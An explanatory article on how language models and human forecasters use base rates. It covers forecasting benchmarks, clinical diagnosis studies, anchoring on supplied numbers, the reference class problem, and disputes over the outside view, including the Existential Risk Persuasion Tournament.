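Builders of forecasting systems have adopted the outside view, although the evidence that it helps models is weak. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket and let models search only for news dated up to the day of each forecast. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The models' instructions include a step headed "Set the outside view first", in which the model is to find a base rate for a suitable reference class and use it as the first estimate. In a later step, the model is to move away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies.

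The instructions also explain how to turn a historical count into a probability. If an event has happened *k* times in *n* years and *t* years remain, the probability that it happens at least once is

1 − exp(−*kt*/*n*)

For an event that happened three times in ten years, with six months to go, the formula gives a probability of 14%. It assumes that the event is equally likely at any time and that one occurrence doesn't affect the next.

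Every model received the outside-view step in every condition, so the study can't show what the step contributes. The conditions differed in whether models could use research tools and whether they kept a notebook from one forecast date to the next. The Metaculus tournament has the same limitation, because all of its own bots were advised to put extra weight on the status quo.

The results do show that the instruction isn't enough. Many of these questions have more than two possible answers, so Ye and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors over all the options and can reach 2. Spreading the probability evenly over the options, which uses no base rates, scores 0.771. Without research tools, four of the 12 models did worse than that, including gpt-oss-120b at 0.896.

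Research tools improved the scores of all 12 models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 0.650 to 0.554 (lower is better), although the market was still better at 0.498. A search can find both news and historical frequencies, and some of the gain clearly came from news. Between one forecast date and the next, scores improved by 0.071 when a lot of new evidence had appeared and by only 0.007 when little had. But models with tools were already about 0.10 ahead early in an event, and that lead could reflect news, better base rates or both.

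The notebook tested whether it helps a model to have its own earlier belief as a prior. It cut the cost per forecast by 8% to 33% for the five models with published prices. Accuracy improved for six models and got worse for the other six.

A simple way to isolate the effect of the outside-view step would be to run the same forecasts again with every reference to base rates removed from the instructions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 3,188 forecasts would cost about $570 without research tools and $14,000 with them. The run without tools would show whether the step helps a model use what it remembers, and the run with tools would show whether it leads the model to search for better base rates.

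Ye and colleagues also used their system for training, which worked better than the instructions alone. They trained a small model, Qwen3-30B, to imitate a larger model's research and forecasts. Training improved its score from 0.924 to 0.749 (lower is better), with the same outside-view step in its instructions before and after. The trained model also made more than twice as many tool calls, so some of the gain probably came from doing more research.

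### Training on outcomes

A developer can also reward a model according to what actually happened, instead of giving it examples to imitate. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) reports a test of this approach on gpt-oss-120b by researchers at Lightning Rod Labs, who developed the training method. Each question asked whether supplies of a product, or supplies from a country, would suffer a shock in the next month. The researchers defined a shock as a rise in a disruption index of at least one standard deviation of its monthly changes.

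The model read recent news, reasoned about it and gave a probability. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. If shocks happen 15% of the time, a model that always answers 40% gets an average reward of −0.57, compared with −0.42 for one that always answers 15%. The reward thus pushes a model toward the true frequency even if the model never mentions that frequency in its reasoning.

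Training used 4,972 questions from January 2022 to September 2025, and the test used 452 from the following four months. Shocks occurred in 14.9% of the training questions and 10.4% of the test questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average calibration error | Share of shocks in its highest tenth of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.079 | 5 points | 35% |
| Always answering 14.9% | 0.095 | | |
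| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 13 points | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.143 | 17 points | 13% |

GPT-5 and the untrained model would both have done better by ignoring the news and repeating the historical rate. Many of their forecasts must have been too high. If every forecast had been too low, the average calibration error could not have exceeded 10.4 points, because shocks occurred 10.4% of the time.

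That looks like base-rate neglect, but the models may not have known the base rate. Turtel and colleagues' sample question gives the size of a standard deviation but not how often shocks happen. A careful reasoner could have estimated the frequency, since a quantity that follows a bell curve is more than one standard deviation above its average about 16% of the time. If the untrained models didn't make this estimate, they may have used a wrong base rate or none. They may also have overestimated what the news implied.

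Training lowered the model's Brier score by 45%, a far larger improvement than people got from the Good Judgment Project's course. The comparison favors the model, because it was trained on thousands of questions in the same form as the test, while the course gave people general advice in under an hour. The result fits Koehler's conclusion that people give base rates more weight when they learn them from experience.

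### Mentioning a base rate and using it

Turtel and colleagues had an automated evaluator look for signs of probabilistic reasoning in the model's answers. The share of answers that explicitly started from a base rate rose from 9% before training to 50% afterwards. Other habits changed at the same time, so the model's gain in accuracy may not have come from using base rates. For example, the share of answers that set out an explicit forecasting model rose from 25% to 96%.

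Whether an answer mentions a base rate is also an imperfect sign of how well the model used one. In Li and Rui's test, GPT-4o named Bayes' rule when judging Adam but still judged by resemblance. A model that has learned from thousands of rewards that shocks are rare may give low probabilities without explaining why, so the half of the trained model's answers with no explicit base rate may still reflect one.

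The scores are more informative than the wording. The untrained model scored 0.143, and a constant forecast of 14.9% would score 0.095. That difference is three quarters of the total gain, so a model could have achieved that much by learning a single number. The rest required telling risky cases from safe ones, which the trained model learned to do to some extent. Of the 46 forecasts in its highest tenth, about 16 were for cases where a shock occurred, compared with 6 before training. These counts are small, and shocks in connected countries and products probably tend to happen together, so the 452 questions provide less evidence than 452 unrelated events would.

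Changing the definition of a shock would show whether the model learned how to work out a base rate or only learned that shocks happen about 15% of the time. If a shock meant a rise of two standard deviations, the base rate under a bell curve would be about 2%. A model that had learned only the 15% figure would forecast far too many shocks, while one that had learned to work out the base rate would lower its forecasts. A simpler experiment would add the historical rate to GPT-5's prompt, to see whether GPT-5 lacked the number or failed to use it.

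## Giving a model the base rate: evidence from clinical cases

Researchers can prompt a model to think of a base rate, or they can supply one. Supplying the right one rules out a wrong base rate as the cause of a bad answer. Medicine is a good field for testing this because researchers often know how common a disease is and how accurate its tests are, and because mistakes can harm patients.

### Probabilities before and after a test

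Models often start from a wrong base rate when they aren't given one. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with 553 American clinicians who had taken part in an earlier survey. Both estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel had worked out the correct ranges from the medical literature.

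One of the five cases was a statistics exercise in which the correct answer after a positive test was 2%. GPT-4 answered 2%, while the median clinician answered 95%. The other four cases described patients, so the clinicians and the model had to supply the base rate and the strength of the test themselves.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and found that it did modestly better than GPT-4 overall. The table uses figures from the 2024 version of their paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. Each cell gives the median probabilities before the test and after a positive result, with the likelihood ratio they imply in brackets.

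| Case | Correct range | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% → 46–65% (2.6) | 80% → 95% (4.8) | 72% → 95% (7.4) | 70% → 95% (8.0) |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% → 3–9% (15–33) | 5% → 50% (19) | 1.4% → 7.8% (6.0) | 0.3% → 2.8% (9.6) |
| Cardiac ischemia | 1–4.4% → 2–11% (2.0–2.7) | 10% → 70% (21) | 2.5% → 69% (86) | 5% → 11% (2.3) |
| Urinary infection | 0–1% → 0–8.3% (about 9) | 20% → 80% (16) | 26% → 90% (26) | 15% → 90% (51) |

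The ratios are rough because they come from medians, but they help separate errors about the base rate from errors about the test. In the breast cancer case, the clinicians judged the strength of the test about correctly. Their answer of 50% was far too high because they started from a base rate roughly 20 times the correct one. GPT-4's base rate was also too high, but it underestimated the strength of the test, and the two errors cancelled out.

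For cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart, GPT-4 started with an accurate base rate but still raised its estimate to 69% after the test result. It may have given the result far too much weight. Or it may have weighted the result correctly but left out the base rate, since applying the test's likelihood ratio of 2.5 to even odds gives 71%, close to GPT-4's answer. Either way, supplying the base rate would probably not have helped, because GPT-4 had just produced an accurate one itself. o1-preview got this case almost exactly right.

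The urinary case involved the wrong reference class. The question described a urinary tract infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without symptoms, which is rarely an infection. Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 accepted the suggested diagnosis, as many clinicians did, and o1-preview seems to have done the same. If o1-preview had started from a 1% probability of infection and given the test result the same weight, it would have answered 34% instead of 90%, which is much better but still too high.

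GPT-4's answers varied less than the clinicians'. After a positive urine test, the middle half of its answers lay between 90% and 95%, while the middle half of the clinicians' lay between 30% and 95%. But GPT-4 was off by 88 points on average and the clinicians by 62. Its median answers on cardiac ischemia were also inconsistent, rising from 2.5% before the test to 5% after a *negative* result.

Five cases are too few to show how often each error occurs, and both models are old. Other studies also find that models are overconfident in their diagnoses. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) found that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident on problems they often got wrong. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that models settle on one diagnosis too early, whereas clinicians keep several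 possibilities open.

### Telling a model where the patients come from

A prompt can convey a base rate without giving a number. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* (2025), Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnose 322 cases from a radiology journal's monthly quiz. The model's three suggestions included the right diagnosis in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the prompt described the cases as coming from a quiz that favors rare diseases, and fell to 59.9% when it described the model as a doctor in a primary care clinic.

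In one case the correct answer was actinomycosis, a rare infection. Claude suggested it only when told about the quiz, and otherwise put pelvic inflammatory disease first. In a real primary care clinic, the more common disease would usually be the better guess. The prompt had given Claude the wrong reference class, so the drop to 59.9% doesn't show bad reasoning.

The study shows that such information moves a model's answers in the right direction, but not whether it moves them far enough. Mentioning the quiz mostly improved the second and third suggestions. Accuracy on the first suggestion rose only from 57.8% to 60.2%, which could be due to chance.

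### Supplying a number

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, did supply numbers. They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. Half later needed a ventilator, and they matched each of these with a patient of the same sex and similar age, in the same kind of unit, who did not. At up to four points during a patient's first day, a model used the vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the probability that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The main model was Qwen3-8B, run without visible reasoning.

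Zeng and Zhang first tested whether seeing its own previous assessment of the patient helps a model. It usually didn't. Qwen3-8B's error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. The average error increased in all eight models they tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

To isolate the effect of the previous risk estimate, they then kept the patient's data fixed, set that estimate to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and left the rest of the previous assessment blank. Each 10-point increase in the previous estimate raised Qwen3-8B's new estimate by about 3 points, and going from 10% to 90% raised it by 26.2 points. In a second set of 2,000 patients, where the model predicted the need for drugs that raise blood pressure, going from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 24.5 points.

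This effect is large enough that an invented number could change the model's estimate as much as a real recovery would. In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang altered the measurements to simulate a marked improvement in a patient's breathing, which lowered the estimate by 25.6 points on average.

Zeng and Zhang also measured accuracy, coding the outcome as 1 if the patient needed a ventilator and 0 if not. The mean error was 0.588 when the supplied number was misleading (10% for a patient who needed a ventilator or 90% for one who didn't) and 0.326 when those numbers were reversed. A model that repeated the supplied number would have had errors of 0.9 and 0.1, and one that ignored it would have had the same error in both conditions.

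The 0.262 gap between the two errors is the 26-point shift measured in another way, so it isn't additional evidence. Replacing a supplied 90% with 10% for a patient who needs a ventilator, or 10% with 90% for one who doesn't, increases the error by exactly as much as it changes the estimate.

The results may not apply to stronger models. The eight models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and only Qwen3-8B was tested with supplied numbers. It was also barely better than chance at ranking cases by risk. In random pairs of one case that led to ventilation and one that didn't, it gave the first a higher risk only 54.5% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always answering 50%.

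These scores are harder to interpret because half of the patients the researchers chose needed a ventilator, while only about 7.5% of the eligible patients in the hospital records did. A model that correctly used the hospital's true rate would have given estimates that were too low for this sample.

### What a shift of 26 points means

A 26-point shift could be too large or too small, depending on where the supplied number came from and how strong the other evidence was. If the number is a sound base rate and the patient's data are uninformative, the estimate should equal the base rate, so raising the base rate from 10% to 90% should raise the estimate by 80 points. If the number is a baseless guess, it should not change the estimate.

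| Supplied number | Patient's data | Correct shift | What a shift of 26 points would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound base rate | Uninformative | 80 points | Severe neglect |
| Sound base rate | Likelihood ratio of 9 | 49 points | Neglect |
| Sound base rate | Likelihood ratio of 25 | 26 points | Correct use |
| Baseless guess | Any | 0 points | Anchoring |

The last row fits Zeng and Zhang's experiment best. The prompt presented the number as the model's assessment from an earlier check, not as the rate for the whole unit. Even a real earlier assessment would have added very little, because the current data already summarized the measurements taken since the patient arrived in intensive care. Giving the earlier estimate extra weight would have counted those measurements twice. Since the number was invented, the model's estimate should hardly have shifted. The result is therefore anchoring,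 although Zeng and Zhang caution against reading it as a human-like mental process.

The same behavior would be base-rate neglect if the number were the true rate for patients like this one and the data provided little evidence. For example, an estimate that rose from 37% to 63% would imply a weight of only about 0.24 on the base rate. A model could therefore give too much weight to a baseless number and too little to a good base rate. Telling it to rely more on supplied numbers would correct the second error but worsen the first.

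A better test would present the same 10% and 90% as the unit's recorded rate, as an earlier guess, and as a number drawn at random. A model that took the source into account would shift its estimate a lot for the recorded rate and not at all for the random number. If the estimate shifted 26 points in every case, the model would be responding to the number regardless of its source.

### Prompts that reduced the pull but not the error

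Zeng and Zhang tried two instructions to make Qwen3-8B depend less on its genuine previous assessments. Telling the model to judge the current data before looking at the previous assessment reduced the average pull toward that assessment by 1.4 points. Warning it that the assessment could be wrong, outdated or overconfident reduced the pull by 1.3 points.

Neither the instruction to judge the data first nor the warning made the estimates more accurate. The instruction left the average error about the same, and the warning raised it by 0.4 points. One possible reason is that the model had to answer in a fixed format without visible reasoning, so it couldn't write down a first estimate before considering the old one. The warning also applied equally to good and bad assessments and gave the model no way to tell them apart.

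A rule applied after the model had answered worked somewhat better. It kept a revision only when changes in the patient's measurements pointed in the same direction, and otherwise used the estimate the model had made without its previous assessment in the prompt. With a moderately strict version of the rule, the error increased in 47% of the cases where it changed, compared with 60% without the rule. But the rule kept only 5.6% of the estimates made with the previous assessment, and the overall error was no lower than with the simplest remedy for this model, which was to leave that assessment out of the prompt.

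### Missing rare diseases

A model can also favor common diseases too much. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOBAYES* that language models do this because common diseases appear more often in their training text. They built MoBayes, a system in which a language model talks to the patient and a separate program calculates the probabilities, and compared it with language models that did both tasks.

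The table shows how often the first diagnosis was correct for 50 simulated patients. The last two columns come from a test in which MoBayes started with either each disease's frequency in the data or equal probabilities for all 49 diseases.

| Diseases | Patients | GPT-5.4 alone | MoBayes, actual frequencies | MoBayes, equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Medium | 17 | 71% | 76% | 65% |
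| Rare | 13 | 54% | 62% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 was about as accurate on rare diseases as on common ones, so these results don't support Kesmen and colleagues' claim that performance drops sharply on rare diseases. They base the claim on a score that combines accuracy with how often the model gave a diagnosis. GPT-5.4 scored 67 on common diseases, 80 on those in between and 61 on rare ones. The drop was clearer in another test, where they generated 50 patients from GPT-5.4's own assumptions about symptoms and its score fell from 95 on common diseases to 75 on rare ones.

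When symptoms fit two diseases equally well, the more common one is the better guess, so someone who follows Bayes' rule will miss more of the rare ones. Even a clear drop in accuracy on rare diseases therefore would not prove that a model over-weights base rates. When the MoBayes program used the actual frequencies, it diagnosed two fewer of the 13 patients with rare diseases correctly and two more of the 17 in the middle group, so its overall accuracy stayed at 70%. To show over-weighting, researchers would have to present the same symptoms with different stated frequencies and find a slope above 1.

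A model that favors common diseases may still be using the wrong base rate. How often a disease appears in text can differ greatly from how often patients have it, since medical journals publish some cases because they are unusual.

Models can still help doctors think of rare diseases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood diseases more accurately after seeing a model's list of possible diagnoses. Such a list can help even if the model ranks the right diagnosis too low.

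### A simple count of words

Success on medical exam questions doesn't show that a model uses base rates well. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, built a simple method for answering such questions from word counts. GPT-4o first picked out five clues from the description of a patient, such as "double vision" and "drooping eyelid". A program then counted how often each possible diagnosis appeared in a large collection of text, and how often it appeared near each clue. It scored each diagnosis as

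frequency of the diagnosis × share of its mentions near clue 1 × … × share of its mentions near clue 5

This is Bayes' rule, simplified by treating the clues as independent and using how often a diagnosis appears in text as its base rate.

The test had 719 questions with five options each, so guessing would score 20%. Using the training text of the small model OLMo 7B, the method answered 46.7% correctly, while OLMo itself answered 44.1% correctly. Using a reconstruction of the training text of LLaMA 65B, an older model, the method scored 44.5% and LLaMA scored 47.0%.

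The models probably weren't just counting words, though, because they and the counting method often got different questions right. OLMo and the counting method were both right on 24.8% of questions, compared with about 20.6% expected by chance given their scores. Current models are far stronger than these two models, so the result mainly shows a weakness of the exam. A method with no information about how many patients have each disease can do as well on it as some language models.

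### Applying the base rate outside the model

Another remedy is to have the model judge only the evidence and let a separate program combine that judgment with the base rate. The program uses Bayes' rule, so it always gives the base rate its full weight. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that updates its list of diagnoses this way after each answer from the patient. Its developers argue that simply adding the answer to the prompt does not guarantee that the model's confidence will change in line with the evidence.

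The model must report the strength of the evidence, not its own estimate of the final probability. In the screening problem with a base rate of 1%, the correct odds after a positive test are 1 to 11. If the model reports those odds and the program treats them as a likelihood ratio, multiplying them by the prior odds of 1 to 99, the result is 0.09% instead of 8.3%, because the program has counted the base rate twice.

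The program also should not read the base rate from the model's word probabilities. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025) has the subtitle "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". The chance that a model writes "pneumonia" next depends on wording as well as on how likely the disease is.

Adjustments to the calculation can reintroduce base-rate neglect. *MedClarify* smooths its probabilities after an update to keep them from becoming too extreme. This divides the log odds between any two diagnoses by a setting called the temperature, *T*. If *T* is 1.2 and each smoothed result becomes the prior for the next question, the original base rate will have only 40% of its proper weight after five questions.

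MoBayes separates the two tasks more strictly. The language model turns each patient reply into a finding, such as "fever: yes", with a rating of how certain the reply was. The program updates the probabilities, chooses the question that should be most informative, and gives a diagnosis once one probability is high enough. This requires figures for how common each disease is and how often each finding occurs with it. The 49 diseases and 314 possible findings make more than 15,000 pairs, and Kesmen and colleagues estimated the frequency for each pair from about a million simulated patient records.

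With those statistics, MoBayes and the small GPT-5.4-nano diagnosed 78% of 50 patients correctly, compared with 60% for the much larger GPT-5.4 alone. But the records came from the same simulation as the test patients, which gave MoBayes information that GPT-5.4 lacked. When Kesmen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 fill in the table from its own knowledge, MoBayes no longer led, scoring 70% to GPT-5.4's 72%. GPT-5.4-nano alone diagnosed 52% correctly, so the separate program still helped the small model considerably.

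Real patients would probably be harder for the program. It treats findings as independent once the disease is known, and Kesmen and colleagues generated each patient's findings that way in the test with GPT-5.4's table. Real symptoms often share a cause, so the program could count the same evidence several times, as a long chain of reasoning might.

The program also depends on the language model to record the evidence correctly. In 49% of MoBayes' wrong diagnoses across six language models, the language model or the simulated patient had introduced several findings that the patient did not have. MoBayes can diagnose only the diseases in its table, although it can decline to answer when no probability is high enough.

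*Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) shows that when a test's accuracy is unknown, the range of possible answers can widen around the original probability whatever the result. Suppose a disease has a base rate of 10%, and a test has a false-positive rate of 50% and a hit rate somewhere between 40% and 80%. A positive result gives a probability between 8% and 15%, and a negative one gives a probability between 4% and 12%. Both ranges include 10%, so neither result shows whether the disease has become more or less likely. A program that forced the model to give a single likelihood ratio would hide this uncertainty.

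Applying the base rate outside the model corrects only some of the errors in the clinical cases above. It would have improved o1-preview's answer on the urinary infection, but would have left GPT-4's answer on cardiac ischemia almost unchanged if GPT-4 really treated the test as that strong. In the urinary case, someone would also have had to notice that the patient had no symptoms and choose the base rate for such patients.

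## Choosing a reference class for an unprecedented case

The usefulness of a base rate depends on which group of cases is chosen to calculate it. A hospital can at least start with its own patients, but a forecaster facing a new kind of event has no obvious group to start with, because the event shares some features with many kinds of past case and closely matches none of them.

### One case, many classes

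The logician John Venn described the difficulty in the 19th century with the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption. To predict how long the man will live, one could look at all men, at Englishmen of at least 50, or at all consumptives, and the prediction would differ for each group. In *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, Theising (2024) credits the philosopher Hans Reichenbach with first calling such a group a reference class.

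Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, describe a case in which using a narrower class would have prevented an insult. The historian John Hope Franklin belonged to a club in Washington where most of the attendants, but few of the members, were black. A woman there gave him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so the narrower class of black people at the club without uniforms contained no attendants.

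The advice gives no answer when a case belongs to two classes and neither contains the other. In an example that Roth and Tolbert take from Bolinger, 1,000 people attended a rodeo and only 10 of them paid. The crowd included 10 boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

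In this example, Alfred must have paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes 11, but only 10 people paid in total, so someone who paid must be in both groups, and only Alfred is. If 20 people had paid, we couldn't tell whether he had. Many philosophers agree with Reichenbach that we can't infer anything about such a case without statistics on the overlap, here Canadian scouts. Thorn argues against this view in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*.

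In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that interpretations of probability that don't define it as a frequency either face a version of this problem too or avoid it only by giving no guidance about what to believe. For example, someone who treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief can allow any consistent set of them. They then don't need to choose a class, but they have no reason to prefer 10% to 99% for Alfred.

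### Combining a narrow class with a broad one

Even when one class contains the other, reliability is a matter of degree. Suppose a company planning a chemical plant of a new design wants to know how likely a serious fire is in the first ten years. Such a fire occurred in 2 of 10 existing plants with a similar design and in 50 of 1,000 other chemical plants.

The narrow class gives 20%, but with only 10 plants the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 56%. The broad class gives 5%, with an interval from 4% to 7%, but most of its plants are quite unlike the new one. The difference between the two rates could be luck. If the 10 similar plants were no more dangerous than the rest, there would be a 9% chance of two or more fires among them.

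The company doesn't have to pick one class. It can use the broad class as the prior and the 10 similar plants as the evidence. The standard tool for this is the *beta-binomial* model, which treats the prior as if it were *m* additional plants with fires at the broad rate:

estimate = (2 + 0.05 × *m*) / (10 + *m*)

The answer depends heavily on *m*, the weight given to the broad class. The middle column of the table shows how much variation in true fire rates between designs each weight implies.

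| Weight on the broad class (*m*) | Typical gap between a design's true rate and 5% | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 points | 12.5% |
| 20 | 5 points | 10% |
| 50 | 3 points | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 5.1% |

The choice of *m* should depend on how far a single design can depart from the broad class's average rate. Having 1,000 plants in the class makes that average more certain but doesn't show how much designs vary, so it doesn't justify setting *m* at 1,000. If the records sort the plants by design, the company can estimate this variation and choose *m* accordingly. Otherwise, *m* is a judgment, and reasonable people could defend any answer between about 6% and 13%.

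### Choosing cases by measured similarity

With enough records, a computer can choose the reference class. In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022) forecast a firm's sales growth by searching earlier years for firms that resembled it on one measure. They might, for example, take every firm whose operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) was within a percentage point of the target firm's. They used the growth of those firms in the following years as the forecast.

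This gives each firm its own class. Analysts more often use fixed groups, such as industries or size bands, but a firm near the edge of a size band may have more in common with firms just across the boundary than with most firms in its own band.

Theising and colleagues tested their method on 303,628 records from 21,808 American firms between 1950 and 2019. For each forecast, they used only outcomes that a forecaster could have known at the time. If the classes are suitable, about a tenth of the actual results should fall in each tenth of the predicted distribution. Classes built on past operating margins did particularly well. Theising later matched firms on several measures at once and required at least 20 past cases in each class. Condensing the measures into a few combined ones improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on the forecast horizon.

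A class can pass this test without being very useful, because the test measures only calibration. If growth rates stayed stable over time, a class of all firms would also pass, even though it would give every firm the same forecast. Another weakness is that the ten-year forecasts are based only on the 48% of firms still in the data after ten years, which excludes any that went bankrupt.

Making many forecasts also helps because the results can expose a bad reference class. Roth and Tolbert consider a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. Suppose one statistical model gives 1,000 patients a 30% chance of returning and another gives the same patients 10%. If 120 return, the first model was badly wrong about this group, and the hospital can correct it. Roth and Tolbert conclude that two models can't keep fitting the evidence equally well while disagreeing widely about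 many people. The argument doesn't help with a single patient, or with an event that will happen at most once.

### Events that have never happened

When an event has never happened, simple counting gives a base rate of zero, and no finite record justifies that much confidence. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed an alternative, the *rule of succession*. If an event occurred in *s* of the last *n* years, the rule puts the probability that it will occur next year at

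(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This is the beta-binomial estimate with a prior equivalent to two additional years of data, one with the event and one without. Under this prior, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before any data are observed.

For an unprecedented accident with a technology invented 80 years ago and widely sold for the past 20, a forecaster could defend counting from either date. Laplace's rule of succession gives an annual probability of 1/22, or 4.5%, after 20 years without an accident, and 1/82, or 1.2%, after 80. The probability of at least one accident over the next decade is 32% in the first case and 11% in the second. The choice of start date alone changes the annual estimate almost fourfold.

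Counting in months raises the first estimate only from 4.5% to 4.7%. The prior matters more. A common variant of the rule adds a half to *s* and 1 to *n*, which gives 2.4% after 20 years and 0.6% after 80. Neither version depends on what the event is, so a physically near-impossible event would get the same estimate as one that engineers expect soon.

### The dispute over the outside view

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether such rough comparisons are worth making. In a 2005 email exchange, Yudkowsky said that no past situation was similar enough to provide an outside view of when AI would arrive. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) replied by suggesting that one could collect past predictions of events that people called incomparable and check how often those predictions came true. Yudkowsky objected that anyone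 who proposes this class already has a good idea of what it will show, and asked why one shouldn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied that detailed judgments are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

Philip Tetlock's research supports Hanson up to a point. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt whether unique events can have probabilities, while others reply that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the reference class. They argue that forecasters can become more accurate about unique geopolitical events. But an election or a border dispute has many predecessors, so success in forecasting such events doesn't show that the outside view works for an event with hardly any predecessors.

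Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called the practice of answering one class with another "reference class tennis". The subject was the *singularity*, a sudden transformation of the world by AI that improves itself. The classes on offer led to very different predictions:

| Proposed by | Reference class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A commenter called taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing will happen |
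| Hanson | The arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry | The economy will start doubling every week or two |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life and the start of design by humans | Forecasts based on past trends will be far too cautious |

Yudkowsky offered the last class only to show how easy it is to come up with one. He accepts the outside view when the new case resembles past cases as much as they resemble each other, like balls from the same barrel. For example, students who plan to finish an essay ten days early but always finish one day early will probably finish one day early again. Hanson's class is much weaker. His *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, counts perhaps five eras of growth and calls the earliest very speculative. Theising would have rejected this class because it has fewer than 20 members.

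Hanson answered that he had never tried to end the discussion with one extrapolation. He saw the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, and wanted to compare the track records of the concepts each side used, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving". This is a fair demand, because someone who reasons from causes instead of reference classes still has to choose which causes to include, and can pick those that favor their conclusion.

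Yudkowsky is right that people can pick a class to fit their conclusion. A forecaster can limit this by listing the plausible classes before working out what each implies, then reporting all the results. *Model combination and adjustment* similarly recommends saying "some outside views" instead of "the outside view".

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects that people use the term for many methods, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several estimates and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. From his memory of conversations, he guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. Sharing the term makes the other methods seem supported by the good evidence for reference classes, which came from studies that did not test them. One reviewer defended the term as a useful reminder and thought that asking people what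 they mean by it would be enough.

The complaint also applies to prompts. A model told to "take the outside view" could look for past cases or repeat the conventional opinion. Repeating the conventional opinion is harder if the prompt asks the model to name the reference class, count its members and give the number of events.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of whether forecasters can settle such disagreements by argument was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risk of global disasters. The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table combines the overall median estimates from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* with the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

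| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction through nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The two groups talked for four months and were rewarded for sharing their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much, and that they disagreed most about the long-run threat from AI.

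The forecasters also disagreed about base rates, even for nuclear weapons, which had 77 years of history. The most common base rate they gave for nuclear catastrophe was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10% of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two in 77 years, depending on whether they treated the bombings as one event. Some excluded the Second World War as an exception, which made the rate zero again. The Forecasting Research Institute describes these choices for all the forecasters together, so it is unclear whether superforecasters and experts tended to use different base rates.

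The choice also matters for a question about the nearer future. Forecasters estimated the probability that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2030, which was about eight years away. A constant rate of two events in 77 years gives 19%, and a rate of one event gives 10%. Laplace's rule with no events in 77 years gives 9%, and the variant that adds a half instead of one gives 5%. The median forecast was 4% among superforecasters and 4.5% among nuclear experts, of whom there were only four. Both medians are close to the lowest of the simple estimates, but that doesn't show how the forecasters reached them.

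Some forecasters tried to get more information from the historical record by counting near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis. This gives a larger reference class but requires a guess at how likely each near miss was to end in nuclear war. If there were ten near misses, the expected number of wars is 0.5 if each had a 5% chance of ending in war, and 2 if each had a 20% chance.

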